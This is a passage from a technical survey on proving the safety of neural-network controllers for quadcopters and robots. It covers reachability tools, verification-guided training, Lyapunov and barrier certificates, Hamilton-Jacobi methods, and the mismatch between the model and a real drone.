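They also trained a policy for a six-variable quadcopter. If the model's units are metres and seconds, the drone starts anywhere in a cube one metre wide, with a speed of up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis, and flies for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. None of the boxes touched either of two round obstacles, and the sampled flights reached the goal. The starting set is far larger than the one in Verisig's proof.

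The model is easier in one respect, though, because the policy chooses the acceleration directly and the drone never has to tilt. The boxes also cover only the control steps. The drone flies about 20 centimetres between steps, so it could clip the edge of the smaller obstacle, which has a radius of 30 centimetres, without the check detecting it.

A term in the loss doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe, because a shorter route may outweigh the penalty for a small overlap with an obstacle. The finished policy still needs a proof, which the bounds from the last round of training provide if they already clear every obstacle.

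*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents DiffReach, a tool that also covers the time between control steps. It combines CROWN with Taylor models of the drone's motion in one differentiable calculation that runs on a GPU. GPUs work best on arrays of fixed size, so DiffReach restricts the Taylor polynomials to linear terms, plus a few that multiply the state by time. For a drone with twelve variables, a linear model has 156 coefficients besides its constants, whereas polynomials of degree three could have 5,460 terms. The loss adds a penalty on large reachable sets to the usual tracking error, and training begins with short flights and small disturbances. The tests include a quadcopter and systems with up to 72 variables.

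### Extending the verified horizon step by step

Starting with short flights helps because an untrained policy's bounds over a long flight are too wide to guide the training. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, built their whole method around this idea, which machine-learning researchers call a curriculum:

1. Take a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and cut the starting set into cells.
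2. Bound the drone's state one step into the flight, and find the cells whose bounds touch an unsafe region.
3. Train on those cells until none are left or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.
4. Store the cells that came close to an unsafe region, and keep training on them later, because a change that fixes step 30 can spoil step 10.
5. Move on to the next step of the flight and repeat.

The loss must decrease as the bounds move clear of an obstacle, so that training can move them in that direction. For an obstacle between a and b and computed positions between l and u, Wu and colleagues give max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0) as an example. Suppose a wall fills the space from 2 to 3 metres and the bounds run from 0.9 to 2.1. The penalty is 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21. Lowering the upper limit by a centimetre reduces it by 0.021, while raising the lower limit by a centimetre reduces it by only 0.001,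 so training mostly moves the upper limit back from the wall. The penalty is zero once the bounds are clear of the wall.

Wu and colleagues replace the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. For the twelve-variable quadcopter, it has two layers of 16 neurons. A flight of several steps then becomes one deep network, which CROWN can bound directly. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, which differs somewhat from the original equations. To save memory and time, they compute a box containing the possible states every few steps and start the next calculation from it. For the same quadcopter with an eight-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 404 seconds to 50.

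Some cells usually still fail at the end of the curriculum. Wu and colleagues group these cells by the requirement they violate, fine-tune a separate copy of the policy for each group, and repeat until every cell has a policy that passes. At the start of a flight, the drone looks up the policy for the cell it starts in and uses that policy for the whole flight.

The comparison includes six other methods of safe reinforcement learning. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. CAP and MBPPO also use a model of the motion, CBF-RL uses a control barrier function (a kind of certificate function), and RESPO estimates which states the policy can reach. The table gives the number of steps for which each method's policy could be verified over the whole starting set.

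| Task | Variables | Steps verified, Wu and colleagues | Steps verified, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues | Reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its lane | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326 to 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287 to 393 |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339 to 411 |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362 to 374 |
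| Quadcopter in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79 to 145 |

None of the six other methods uses a verifier's bounds in training, and their policies are, as expected, harder to verify. A policy can be safe in almost every test and still be hard to verify. With moving obstacles, PPO-Lag's quadcopter was safe for 500 steps from 99.7% of ten million sampled starts, but the tool could verify 0.0% of the starting set for 50 steps. With fixed obstacles, the tool could verify 60.4% of the starting set for the best of the six methods.

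The six-variable quadcopter here differs from the one in Verisig's proof. It moves only in a vertical plane, but its state includes its angle and rotation rate, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the 50-step proofs cover one second of flight. The only evidence of safety after that comes from simulation, where the policies stayed safe for the full ten seconds from every sampled start.

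### Training on sets of states

Bounding a whole flight in every round of training takes a lot of computation. The method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes less because it applies sets to one decision at a time. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, the policy and a critic, which estimates how good a command is in a given state. The set-based version surrounds each state with a zonotope and computes the corresponding zonotope of commands. It stores both and passes them to the critic, which produces a set of estimates instead of a single number.

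One part of the critic's loss pulls the centre of this set towards the target value, just as ordinary training does with a single estimate. But the method passes gradients for the whole set back through the critic and then the policy, so each update depends on how the policy responds to a neighbourhood of states. This discourages sharp changes in the command between neighbouring states, which would widen the bounds at every control step.

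ARCH-COMP's navigation benchmark, NAV, tests whether this kind of training helps. A robot has four variables (two for position, plus heading and speed), and its policy sets how fast the heading and speed change. The robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide around the point (3, 3). It must be in a square around (0, 0) after six seconds, and an obstacle that fills the square from 1 to 2 in both directions lies on the straight line between them. The benchmark has two policies, one from standard reinforcement learning and one from set-based training. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and issue a command every 0.2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

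| Tool | Standard policy | Set-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s | verified, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | verified, 33 s |

CORA was 181 times faster on the set-trained policy, mainly because it had to split sets repeatedly to verify the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard policy and 25 for the set-trained one. It was only six times faster on the set-trained policy, probably because it checks many pieces in parallel.

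This is the clearest evidence that training can make a policy easier to verify. The networks are the same size and perform the same task, and CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both policies correct, so a policy that nearly fails can't explain the slower proofs. But the comparison involves only one policy of each kind, and training results vary from run to run, so another pair might show a smaller or larger difference.

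### Repairing the policy where the proof fails

Retraining after a failed proof can create new failures, because changing the network's weights affects its commands in every state. Blocking the command that leads directly to a collision may not help, because the controller may have made the mistake several steps earlier.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, alternate between verifying a policy and repairing it locally. Their method, ReachECO, requires a policy that divides the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and issues one fixed command in each. They use networks that can be trained in the usual way but then run as circuits of small lookup tables. A repair can then change the command in one cell without changing the others.

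ReachECO follows the reachable set forward until part of it fails, then searches for another command that keeps that part safe. If there is none, it goes back one control step and searches for a command that leaves a safe choice in every cell the robot might enter next. It keeps going back until it finds a repair or reaches the start. Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so the method has to find a combination that satisfies them all. It then patches the policy and resumes verification from the earliest step the change affects.

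Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends and that any policy it certifies is safe. If the search tries every available command, it also finds a repair whenever the computed bounds can show that one exists. They repaired unsafe policies for adaptive cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions.

A quadcopter would be harder to verify. As in Verisig's proof, the number of possible command sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, although the method only has to examine the cells the drone can reach.

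Wu and colleagues use a different method to prevent retraining from undoing earlier proofs. They keep the old policy for every starting cell that has already passed verification and use the fine-tuned copy only for cells that failed.

### Cautious training and verification afterwards

Some engineers train a policy to be cautious and verify it only after training. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for a wheeled robot that measures distances with a laser scanner. Their training limits the average time the robot spends too close to an obstacle in the worst 10% of runs. They then use the verification tool POLAR to bound the commands the policy could give if every input were off by up to 0.01. From these bounds they take nine commands, simulate each for one control interval,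 and count the state as safe if none leads to a collision.

The robot reached its goal in 98.3% of simulated runs, and 99.1% of the states along its routes passed the test. RCPO, a method that limits the average cost, had the lowest average cost, but only 97.4% of its states passed. He and colleagues conclude that caution about the worst runs makes a policy much easier to verify. The evidence seems weak. TD3, which has no safety constraint, came second with 98.4%, and the gap of 0.7 percentage points is about as large as the variation between training runs.

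The percentage is also a poor measure of collisions, since a run that passes the test in 99 states and crashes in the hundredth scores 99%. In 500 trials with a real robot, the collision rate was 8.0%, up from 1.7% in simulation, while the share of safe states stayed almost the same at 99.2%. He and colleagues point out that only the bounds on the commands are guaranteed, and that the collision check is a sampled test that proves nothing about the closed loop. Computing even these bounds required a network with only 26 neurons per hidden layer and took 2.5 seconds per state.

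### Lost performance and twelve variables

Training for verifiability can make a policy worse at its task. In Wu and colleagues' results, the largest loss was in lane keeping, where their policy earned 44% less reward than the best other method. The reward in that task measures how close the car stays to the middle of the lane and to its target speed. The planar quadcopters lost almost no reward, and the car among moving obstacles earned more than it did under any other method. The twelve-variable quadcopter earned less than it did under five of the six other methods, but the differences were about as large as the variation between flights.

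A more serious limitation for the twelve-variable quadcopter is that the proof covers only 0.3 seconds of flight (15 steps of 0.02 seconds). This is enough to rule out one kind of crash, because the drone can start five centimetres above the ground and in free fall would hit it after a tenth of a second. But the proof covers little of the route past the obstacles. It also needed more than one policy, because the best single policy passed for only 74.7% of the starting set, compared with about 97% for the planar quadcopters over 50 steps.

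Other tools have verified the twelve-variable policy in ARCH-COMP's QUAD benchmark over five seconds of flight, though without obstacles. The difference may be partly due to how the tools compute bounds. Wu and colleagues need bounds that are fast enough for training, and the boxes they pass on lose relations between the variables that CORA and POLAR keep. But CORA and POLAR take at least half a minute for one QUAD proof, which is too long to repeat in every round of training.

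The NAV results suggest a way around this, because set-based training needs bounds for only one decision at a time, and a more precise tool can then produce the full proof. QUAD has only one policy, so the competition can't yet show whether this works for a quadcopter. Verifying a set-trained policy for the same task would test this directly, especially with JuliaReach, which has not yet verified QUAD for the full starting set.

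## Can safety be proved for unlimited time?

Simplified quadcopter models can be proved safe for unlimited time. The quadcopter proofs described so far cover at most eight seconds, and most flights last longer. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, raise the same problem for adaptive cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is. Proofs without a time limit exist for quadcopter models with six variables and, in a restricted form, for one with ten. For the full twelve-variable equations, the evidence still comes from simulated flights.

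### When a flowpipe closes on itself

A flowpipe normally proves nothing about what happens after its time horizon. It covers all later time, however, if the set of states at the end of one control step lies entirely inside the set at an earlier step. Every flight then continues from a state that the tool has already followed, so it stays within the part of the flowpipe between those two sets indefinitely.

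In the earlier distance example, the policy roughly halves the drone's distance from its goal, so the computed set fits inside the starting set after one control step. The drone starts between −1 and 1, and after that step it is between −0.55 and 0.55. If the first control step is safe, all later ones are too. The tool that keeps only the range of the commands computes −1.55 to 1.55 for the same step, and its sets never fit inside earlier ones.

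The later set has to fit inside the earlier one in all twelve variables at once. The starting set of the QUAD benchmark can't be the earlier set, because it fixes every angle and rotation rate at zero, and these vary as soon as the drone moves. A set from later in the flight might work, but only if the policy also stops the drone from drifting north or east, which QUAD does not require.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

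A certificate function replaces the chain of sets with conditions on a single control step. It assigns a number V(x) to every state x. Suppose the drone should end up hovering in the state x\*, and the closed loop takes it from x to x′ in one control step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require that in a region S around x\*,

- V(x\*) = 0,
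- V(x) > 0 for every other state, and
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed positive number.

A function that meets these conditions is a Lyapunov function. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum hangs still. With κ = 0.1, V halves about every seven control steps, so it tends to zero and the drone approaches hover.

The argument fails if a flight leaves S, because V may rise outside it. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a box and define S as the states in the box where V is below some level ρ. Since V never rises in S, it cannot exceed ρ during a flight, and a further condition ensures that the flight does not leave through the side of the box. When differential equations describe the motion, the rate of change of V must be negative along every flight, which means ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 everywhere except at x\*.

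A barrier function proves that the drone avoids collisions, but not that it reaches its goal. The function's value is at or below some threshold in every starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and no flight crosses from the lower side to the higher. The value doesn't have to keep decreasing during a flight, so a barrier function can certify a drone that circles a field forever. A barrier function normally applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, although *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) applies a trained one to new maps without retraining.

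A single function V can prove both that the drone reaches its goal and that it avoids unsafe states. V must never be negative, and it must be at most ρ in every starting state and above ρ in every unsafe state. It must also fall by at least ε per control step whenever it is at most ρ and the drone is outside the goal. If V meets these conditions, the drone can't enter an unsafe state. It also can't stay outside the goal for more than ρ/ε control steps, because V would become negative.

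Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, report that they certified a spacecraft-docking policy with a combined function of this kind, while several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same task. They also used k-induction, which starts from an arbitrary state and follows the closed loop for k steps, to verify that the spacecraft reaches the dock. This proof only requires a measure of progress, such as the distance to the dock, to fall over several steps, so it may rise in between.

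### A level set between the start and a wall

A drone that moves along a line is enough to show a complete proof. Let x be its position in metres, with the hover point at 0 and a wall at 1.6, and let v be its velocity. The policy sets the acceleration to −x − v, which pulls the drone back to the hover point and slows it down. The drone starts within a metre of the hover point, moving at up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction. Consider the function

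V = x² + xv + v².

Since x changes at the rate v, and v at the rate −x − v, the rate of change of V is

2xv + (v² − x² − xv) − (2xv + 2v²) = −V.

V therefore falls along every flight, to about 37% of its value each second.

The largest value of V in the starting set is 1.75, which occurs when the drone is at x = 1 and moving towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second. At the wall, V is at least 1.92 at any velocity. The level 1.8 lies between these two values, so no flight from the starting set can reach the wall, however long it lasts.

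With position plotted on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical, the starting set is a rectangle around the origin, two units wide and one tall. The wall is a vertical line at 1.6, and everything to its right is unsafe. The curve V = 1.8 is an ellipse that slants from upper left to lower right. It encloses the rectangle, and its rightmost point is five centimetres short of the wall. Flights cross the ellipse only inwards.

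The ellipse's slant accounts for the drone's momentum. At 1.2 metres, a drone moving towards the wall at 1.5 metres per second will hit it, so this state is outside the ellipse. The state of a drone at the same position but moving away at 1 metre per second is inside, a distinction that a rule based on position alone could not make.

The same function, V, also proves that the drone reaches its goal. When V is at most 0.0075, the drone is within 10 centimetres of the hover point and moving no faster than 0.1 metres per second. V falls from 1.75 to 0.0075 in 5.5 seconds, so every flight is in this goal region by then and stays there.

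### Searching for states that break the certificate

For a quadcopter with a neural-network policy, nobody can find V by hand like this. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, use a second network for V and train it together with the policy:

1. The two networks provide a candidate policy and a candidate V.
2. A mixed-integer solver searches a box of states for the one that violates the conditions most.
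3. If it finds a violation, training adjusts both networks to reduce it.
4. The loop repeats until the solver proves that no violation is left.

A state that violates the conditions does not necessarily lead to a crash. The policy may be good but V a poor certificate for it, so training changes both the policy and V.

Some of the conditions hold by construction. Dai and colleagues subtract the network's value at x\* from its output, so V is zero there, and they build the policy so that it issues the hover command at x\*. The solver then only has to check that V is positive elsewhere and decreases over time.

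Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using the counterexamples. One adds them to a growing training set, and the other adjusts the weights directly against the worst violation. For a pendulum with two variables, the training set method took 8 seconds and the direct method took 224. For a quadcopter with twelve variables, the training set method had not succeeded after five days, while the direct method took 66 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that a limited number of counterexamples covers a twelve-dimensional space too thinly, so fixing them causes violations elsewhere. They do not consider the comparison conclusive because it included only three quadcopter runs.

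During training, Yang and colleagues replace the slow solver with a quick gradient search for counterexamples, which moves many states at once, each in a direction that increases the violation. This search can miss violations, so they run α,β-CROWN on the finished networks to obtain the proof.

They also changed the condition itself. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and then used the largest level set that fits inside it. For a quadcopter, the box includes states such as a drone on its side moving at 4 metres per second, from which it may not recover. With this requirement, the gradient search kept finding violations and training never succeeded. Yang and colleagues instead require that every state x in the box satisfies

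V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in the box.

States outside the level set now pass the check automatically, and the certified region can also extend to the sides of the box. For example, suppose every state in a square moves straight towards the centre, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The older method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the newer one certifies the whole square. In six dimensions, the largest ball inside a cube fills only 8% of the cube's volume.

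### Quadcopter proofs from 2021 to 2024

Dai and colleagues proved their twelve-variable result for a neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. The network used a ReLU-type activation function because their solver accepts only piecewise-linear functions. Its mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times larger than for their simpler systems, because a more accurate network would have been too big for the solver. In flights simulated with the original equations, V sometimes rose, which cannot happen with a valid certificate, so the proof does not carry over to those equations. The drone still reached hover in every simulated flight, so the policy seems good.

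Yang and colleagues verified a simpler drone without this substitution. Their quadcopter moves in a vertical plane, and its six variables are horizontal position, vertical position, tilt, and the rate of change of each. The policy has two layers of eight neurons, and V is a quadratic function. They searched for the certified region in a box that extends 0.75 metres from the hover point in each direction and includes tilts of up to 90 degrees. Verification took 1.1 hours.

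In a second task, the drone has to fly level one metre above flat ground without knowing its own state. A simulated lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays spread over 54 degrees. Another small network uses these distances to estimate the drone's height and tilt, and how fast each is changing. V therefore takes eight inputs, the true values of these four variables and the errors in their estimates. If V falls to zero, the drone settles at the right height and the estimates become exact. The drone can start up to 10 centimetres from the right height, and its initial height estimate can be off by up to 5 centimetres.

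Verifying the lidar policy took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the first formal certificate of this kind for a quadcopter that relies on sensor readings. They assume that the lidar has no measurement noise and that only the initial state is uncertain, so the proof is still far from covering a real sensor.

Bounds can guide this kind of training too. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole box with smaller boxes and computes a CROWN bound on the worst violation in each. Training reduces these bounds rather than the violations at individual states. Whenever a small box fails, the method splits it in two along the variable whose split lowers the loss most, so the boxes become smallest where the proof is hardest.

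| Task | Verification time, Yang and colleagues | Verification time, Shi and colleagues | Increase in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadcopter, known state | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times |
| Planar quadcopter, simulated lidar | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

These gains in volume correspond to much smaller gains in width. If the region grew evenly in every variable, 16 times the volume in six variables would make it about 59% wider in each, and 164 times the volume in eight variables would make it about 89% wider.

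Both methods model the drone's state only at each control step, so their proofs, like FABRIC's, don't rule out a collision between steps.

### Continuous motion and more variables

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, work directly with the differential equations. They train V to resemble a function based on a theorem by Zubov. This function adds up the drone's distance from hover over its whole future flight and compresses the total to a number between 0 and 1. If a flight never settles, the total is infinite and the number is 1, so the states with values below 1 are exactly those from which the drone reaches hover. During training, they sample states both inside and outside their current estimate of this region, and enlarge the box whenever successful flights leave it.

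For the planar quadcopter, the resulting region was on average about 150,000 times as large as the one from Shi and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues tested this region only with a gradient search, which found no counterexamples. They proved the weaker property that a flight starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leaves it. A continuous flight would have to pass through the thin layer where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001 to get out, so they only had to show that V decreases over time in that layer. This makes V a barrier function, and a drone that starts in the set will never hit an obstacle outside it.

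Even this thin layer took 58 hours to verify. The rate of change of V is calculated by multiplying the slope of V along each state variable by that variable's rate of change, then adding the results. Linear bounds on these products are loose, so a proof for continuous motion takes far longer than one for a model that jumps between control steps, but it covers every moment of the flight.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy for a twelve-variable quadcopter. Longer gradient searches kept finding states that violated the certificate's conditions. But more than a million simulated flights from random starting states in the region all converged, which suggests that fewer than about three in a million starting states fail to converge.

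*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) states that neural Lyapunov functions have been verified for systems of six to twelve variables. The twelve-variable system seems to be Dai and colleagues' quadcopter, for which they verified a neural network's approximation of the equations. More recent work still often uses the planar model. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses the same box and policy size as Yang and colleagues. In one group of VNN-COMP 2026 tasks, tools must prove that V decreases in randomly chosen rings around hover. Ladner and colleagues report that a small ReLU network again replaces the planar quadcopter's equations in these tasks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) lists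 higher-dimensional systems as future work.

Wind weakens what a Lyapunov function can prove, because a gust can push a hovering drone away from x\*, which raises V. The planar quadcopter in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) faces a changing horizontal wind. The states where V might not decrease all lie within a distance of 0.12 from hover, so the drone settles near the hover point rather than exactly on it. However, the wind is very weak. If the model's units are metres and seconds, the wind accelerates the drone by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, which a tilt of 0.02 degrees would offset.

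*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) verifies a quadcopter model with ten variables, the largest among these results. It proves that any two flights approach each other, rather than that all flights approach one point. A second network defines the distance between two states, and this distance shrinks at a rate of at least 10% per second while both flights stay in a certain region. One of the two flights can be a plan, so a drone that starts slightly off the plan converges to it. The region spans 20 metres in each direction, with speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

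To verify this condition, the tool must show that a ten-by-ten matrix, whose entries are known only to lie within limits, never has a certain property. Checking every combination of upper and lower limits would mean 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but a known theorem reduces them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Training and verification took 644 seconds, much less than Li and colleagues needed for six variables.

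The proof guarantees that a drone stays in the region if it starts close to a plan running well inside it. It does not guarantee this for every starting point in the region, and in simulation some flights left the region before returning. A simple estimate by Harapanahalli and colleagues implies that a drone hovering in the middle of the region, if displaced by up to 5.5 centimetres with no other error, stays within 39 centimetres of the hover point forever. Verisig proved a similar bound of 32 centimetres along each axis for a drone starting up to five centimetres off, but only for six seconds.

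This result is close to the proof suggested earlier, of how far a realistic quadcopter strays from a plan, but the model leaves out two difficulties. First, the policy sets how fast the thrust and angles change, so the drone can start or stop turning instantly. Second, these rates have no limits. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded commands to future work.

### What the best possible controller could do

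A learned policy can only be safe in states from which some controller could avoid a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes these states by treating flight as a game between the controller and disturbances such as wind. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it. The value function W(x, T) is the smallest distance that occurs during the next T seconds if the controller always makes the best choice and the wind always does its worst. It starts from W(x, 0) = l(x) and satisfies

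∂W/∂T = min(0, max over u of min over d of ∇W · f(x, u, d)),

where u is the command and d the disturbance. The outer minimum with zero is there because looking further ahead can reveal a closer approach to the obstacle but can't undo an earlier one. If W is zero or less, the wind can force a collision whatever the controller does. The set of these states is the backward reachable tube.

Suppose a drone flies straight towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5.7 metres per second squared, which corresponds to a tilt of 30 degrees in the simplified model. Without wind, it needs 8.8 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall, no policy can prevent a crash. At 12 metres, W is 3.2 and the best controller stops in time, but a policy that brakes at half strength needs 17.5 metres and hits the wall. A positive W therefore proves only that some safe policy exists. To verify the learned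 policy, one has to put its command into the equation in place of the best command.

The result holds for unlimited time if W stops changing as T grows. In the example, the drone comes to rest after 1.8 seconds, and increasing T further does not change W. The calculation also provides a controller, which picks the command that keeps W as large as possible.

Classical methods store W on a grid of states. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes them as accurate but limited to systems with relatively few dimensions. With 50 points per variable and four bytes per point, a grid needs 62.5 gigabytes for six variables, 3.1 terabytes for seven, and nearly a billion terabytes for a twelve-variable quadcopter model. An ordinary computer can therefore handle only about six variables.

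### Neural value functions

DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equation at sampled states and times. Memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method can handle larger systems. But the network only approximates the solution and may be wrong between the samples. For example, it could give the drone at 8 metres a positive value, which would mean wrongly classifying an unavoidable crash as avoidable.

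*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) restores the guarantee by proving that the network's value differs from the true value by at most some ε everywhere. A state is certainly safe if its computed value is above ε, and certainly in the tube if it is below −ε. Values in between are inconclusive. If ε were 2 metres, the drone in the braking example would have to stay at least 10.8 metres from the wall instead of 8.8.

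This margin depends on the network's worst error, so a large error in one part of the state space enlarges the region treated as unsafe everywhere. *ConDR* (2026) criticises this and instead trains the network to err on the low side, because a value that is too high can hide a collision, while one that is too low only makes the method reject some safe states. But training at sampled states can't ensure that every error is on the low side, so the finished network still needs a formal check before its tube counts as proof.

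### Reusing a proof from logic

Control engineers have already proved that some control rules that don't use neural networks are safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE, which transfers such a proof to a learned policy. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that gives the permitted commands in each state, usually more than one. Engineers write the envelope and the equations of motion in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with moving objects. A theorem prover then checks that no permitted sequence of commands leads to a collision.

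For the drone and the wall, the envelope could permit any command that leaves the drone with enough room to stop once the control step ends. If the drone is at distance s, flying towards the wall at speed v, and can brake at B, it has enough room as long as s > v²/(2B). Logicians call this condition an invariant because it holds at the start and every permitted command preserves it. With the numbers above and a control step of 0.1 seconds, a drone 12 metres from the wall may speed up by 2 metres per second squared. At 9.5 metres it must slow down, and braking fully is still safe.

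VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on the network alone. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the policy must give a permitted command. If it does, the invariant still holds after the control step, so the next command is also permitted, and the same argument applies to every later step. The network verifier doesn't have to analyze the drone's motion, because the logical proof already covers it.

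The question is hard for existing tools because the braking rule contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, encloses the curved conditions between linear ones, passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier, and checks any counterexample against the original condition. The procedure is sound and complete if the network has ReLU-type activation functions and the conditions are polynomials.

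One test used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network handles one previous advisory and has 270 neurons in six layers. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks analysed were proved safe for unlimited time, each in less than half an hour. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a network that had advised a climb reversed its advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. In another test, a policy for steering an airship through wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the state space.

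Teuber and colleagues do not cover quadcopters, and their approach would need an envelope for one. The braking rule above is not enough, because a real quadcopter keeps flying towards the wall while it tilts back to brake. A valid rule would have to account for the current tilt and rotation rate as well as speed and distance, and someone would have to prove it before VerSAILLE could use it.

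## Does a proof about the model hold for the drone in the air?

A proof about a model holds for a real drone only if the model allows for everything the drone does. The twelve equations of the QUAD benchmark describe a rigid body in still air whose commands take effect at once, and no real quadcopter behaves exactly like that. Even a small mismatch can matter. Dai and colleagues certified a network that approximated the equations, but the certificate did not carry over to the equations themselves. Engineers can allow for mismatches by adding a bounded disturbance to the model, but they need evidence that the bound is large enough.

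### What the standard equations leave out

Rotors need time to change speed. In *Safe Flight Envelope Prediction and Experimental Validation of Multirotor UAV*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Kaffa (2023) found that a small quadcopter's rotors had time constants of 0.023 to 0.033 seconds, meaning they took that long to complete 63% of a change in speed. If the torque follows its command with a time constant of 0.03 seconds, a drone that starts from rest reaches 71% of the rotation rate and 57% of the angle that the QUAD equations predict after one control step of 0.1 seconds. The drone therefore starts to brake or turn later than the model predicts, which matters most near an obstacle.

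The QUAD equations also leave out drag and ground effect, the extra lift that rotors produce close to the ground. Drag depends on the drone's speed relative to the air around it. In still air it helps a drone stop, so leaving it out makes a proof more cautious. In a tailwind faster than the drone, drag pushes the drone towards the wall. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) computes drag separately for each rotor, along with a torque that turns the drone, and also models ground effect. A drone that gets more lift during landing than its model predicts may float above its goal.

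Extra mass can keep the real drone out of its goal even if the proof about the model is correct. QUAD's drone weighs 1.4 kilograms, and its thrust equals its weight plus a correction from the policy. If a payload makes the real drone 5% heavier, hovering takes 0.69 newtons more than the model assumes. The policy has no memory of past errors, so it commands the extra thrust only while the drone is below its target altitude. If the policy would hover the 1.4-kilogram drone at exactly one metre, it must add more than 11 newtons per metre of error to keep the heavier drone within the benchmark's six-centimetre margin. With a weaker response, the heavier drone settles below the goal. A draining battery can have the same effect, because the rotors then give less thrust for the same command.

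Commands also arrive late, since sensors and networks take time. In the earlier distance example, the policy u = −x halves the drone's distance from the goal in each control step and never takes it past the goal. If each command arrives one control step late, a drone that has been hovering one metre away moves to 0.5 metres, then to the goal, and then 25 centimetres past it. It would hit a wall 20 centimetres beyond the goal, which it never reaches in the model without delay.

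The policy also acts on an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. In Kaffa's test flights, a motion-capture system lost track of the drone when it pitched beyond about 60 degrees. The drone's own estimate gave smaller angles than motion capture when the nose went up and larger ones when it went down. (Errors from cameras are harder to bound, as the next section explains.)

### Adding a disturbance set

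The usual remedy is an extra term in the equations of motion:

ẋ = f(x, u) + G d(t), with d(t) in D at every moment.

The disturbance set D contains every push d for which the proof must hold, and the matrix G determines which variables the push affects. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses this form and lets the limit on d vary with the state, so the limit could be larger near the ground, for example. Errors in the estimated state enter through the policy instead, so the command in step i becomes uᵢ = κ(x(iδ) + eᵢ), where eᵢ can be any error in a set E.

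A tool that follows the flight step by step must now enlarge the current set of states by E before it bounds the network's output, and then enclose the motion for every possible signal d. If gusts can accelerate the drone by up to 0.5 metres per second squared in either direction, each 0.1-second control step adds 0.05 metres per second to both ends of the velocity range and 2.5 millimetres to both ends of the position range. Over QUAD's five seconds, such gusts could move the drone by up to 6.25 metres if the policy did not correct for them. Because the wind can change at any time, the tool can't represent it by a single symbol that later cancels. It must either introduce new symbols at each of the 50 control steps or add the gusts to the remainder.

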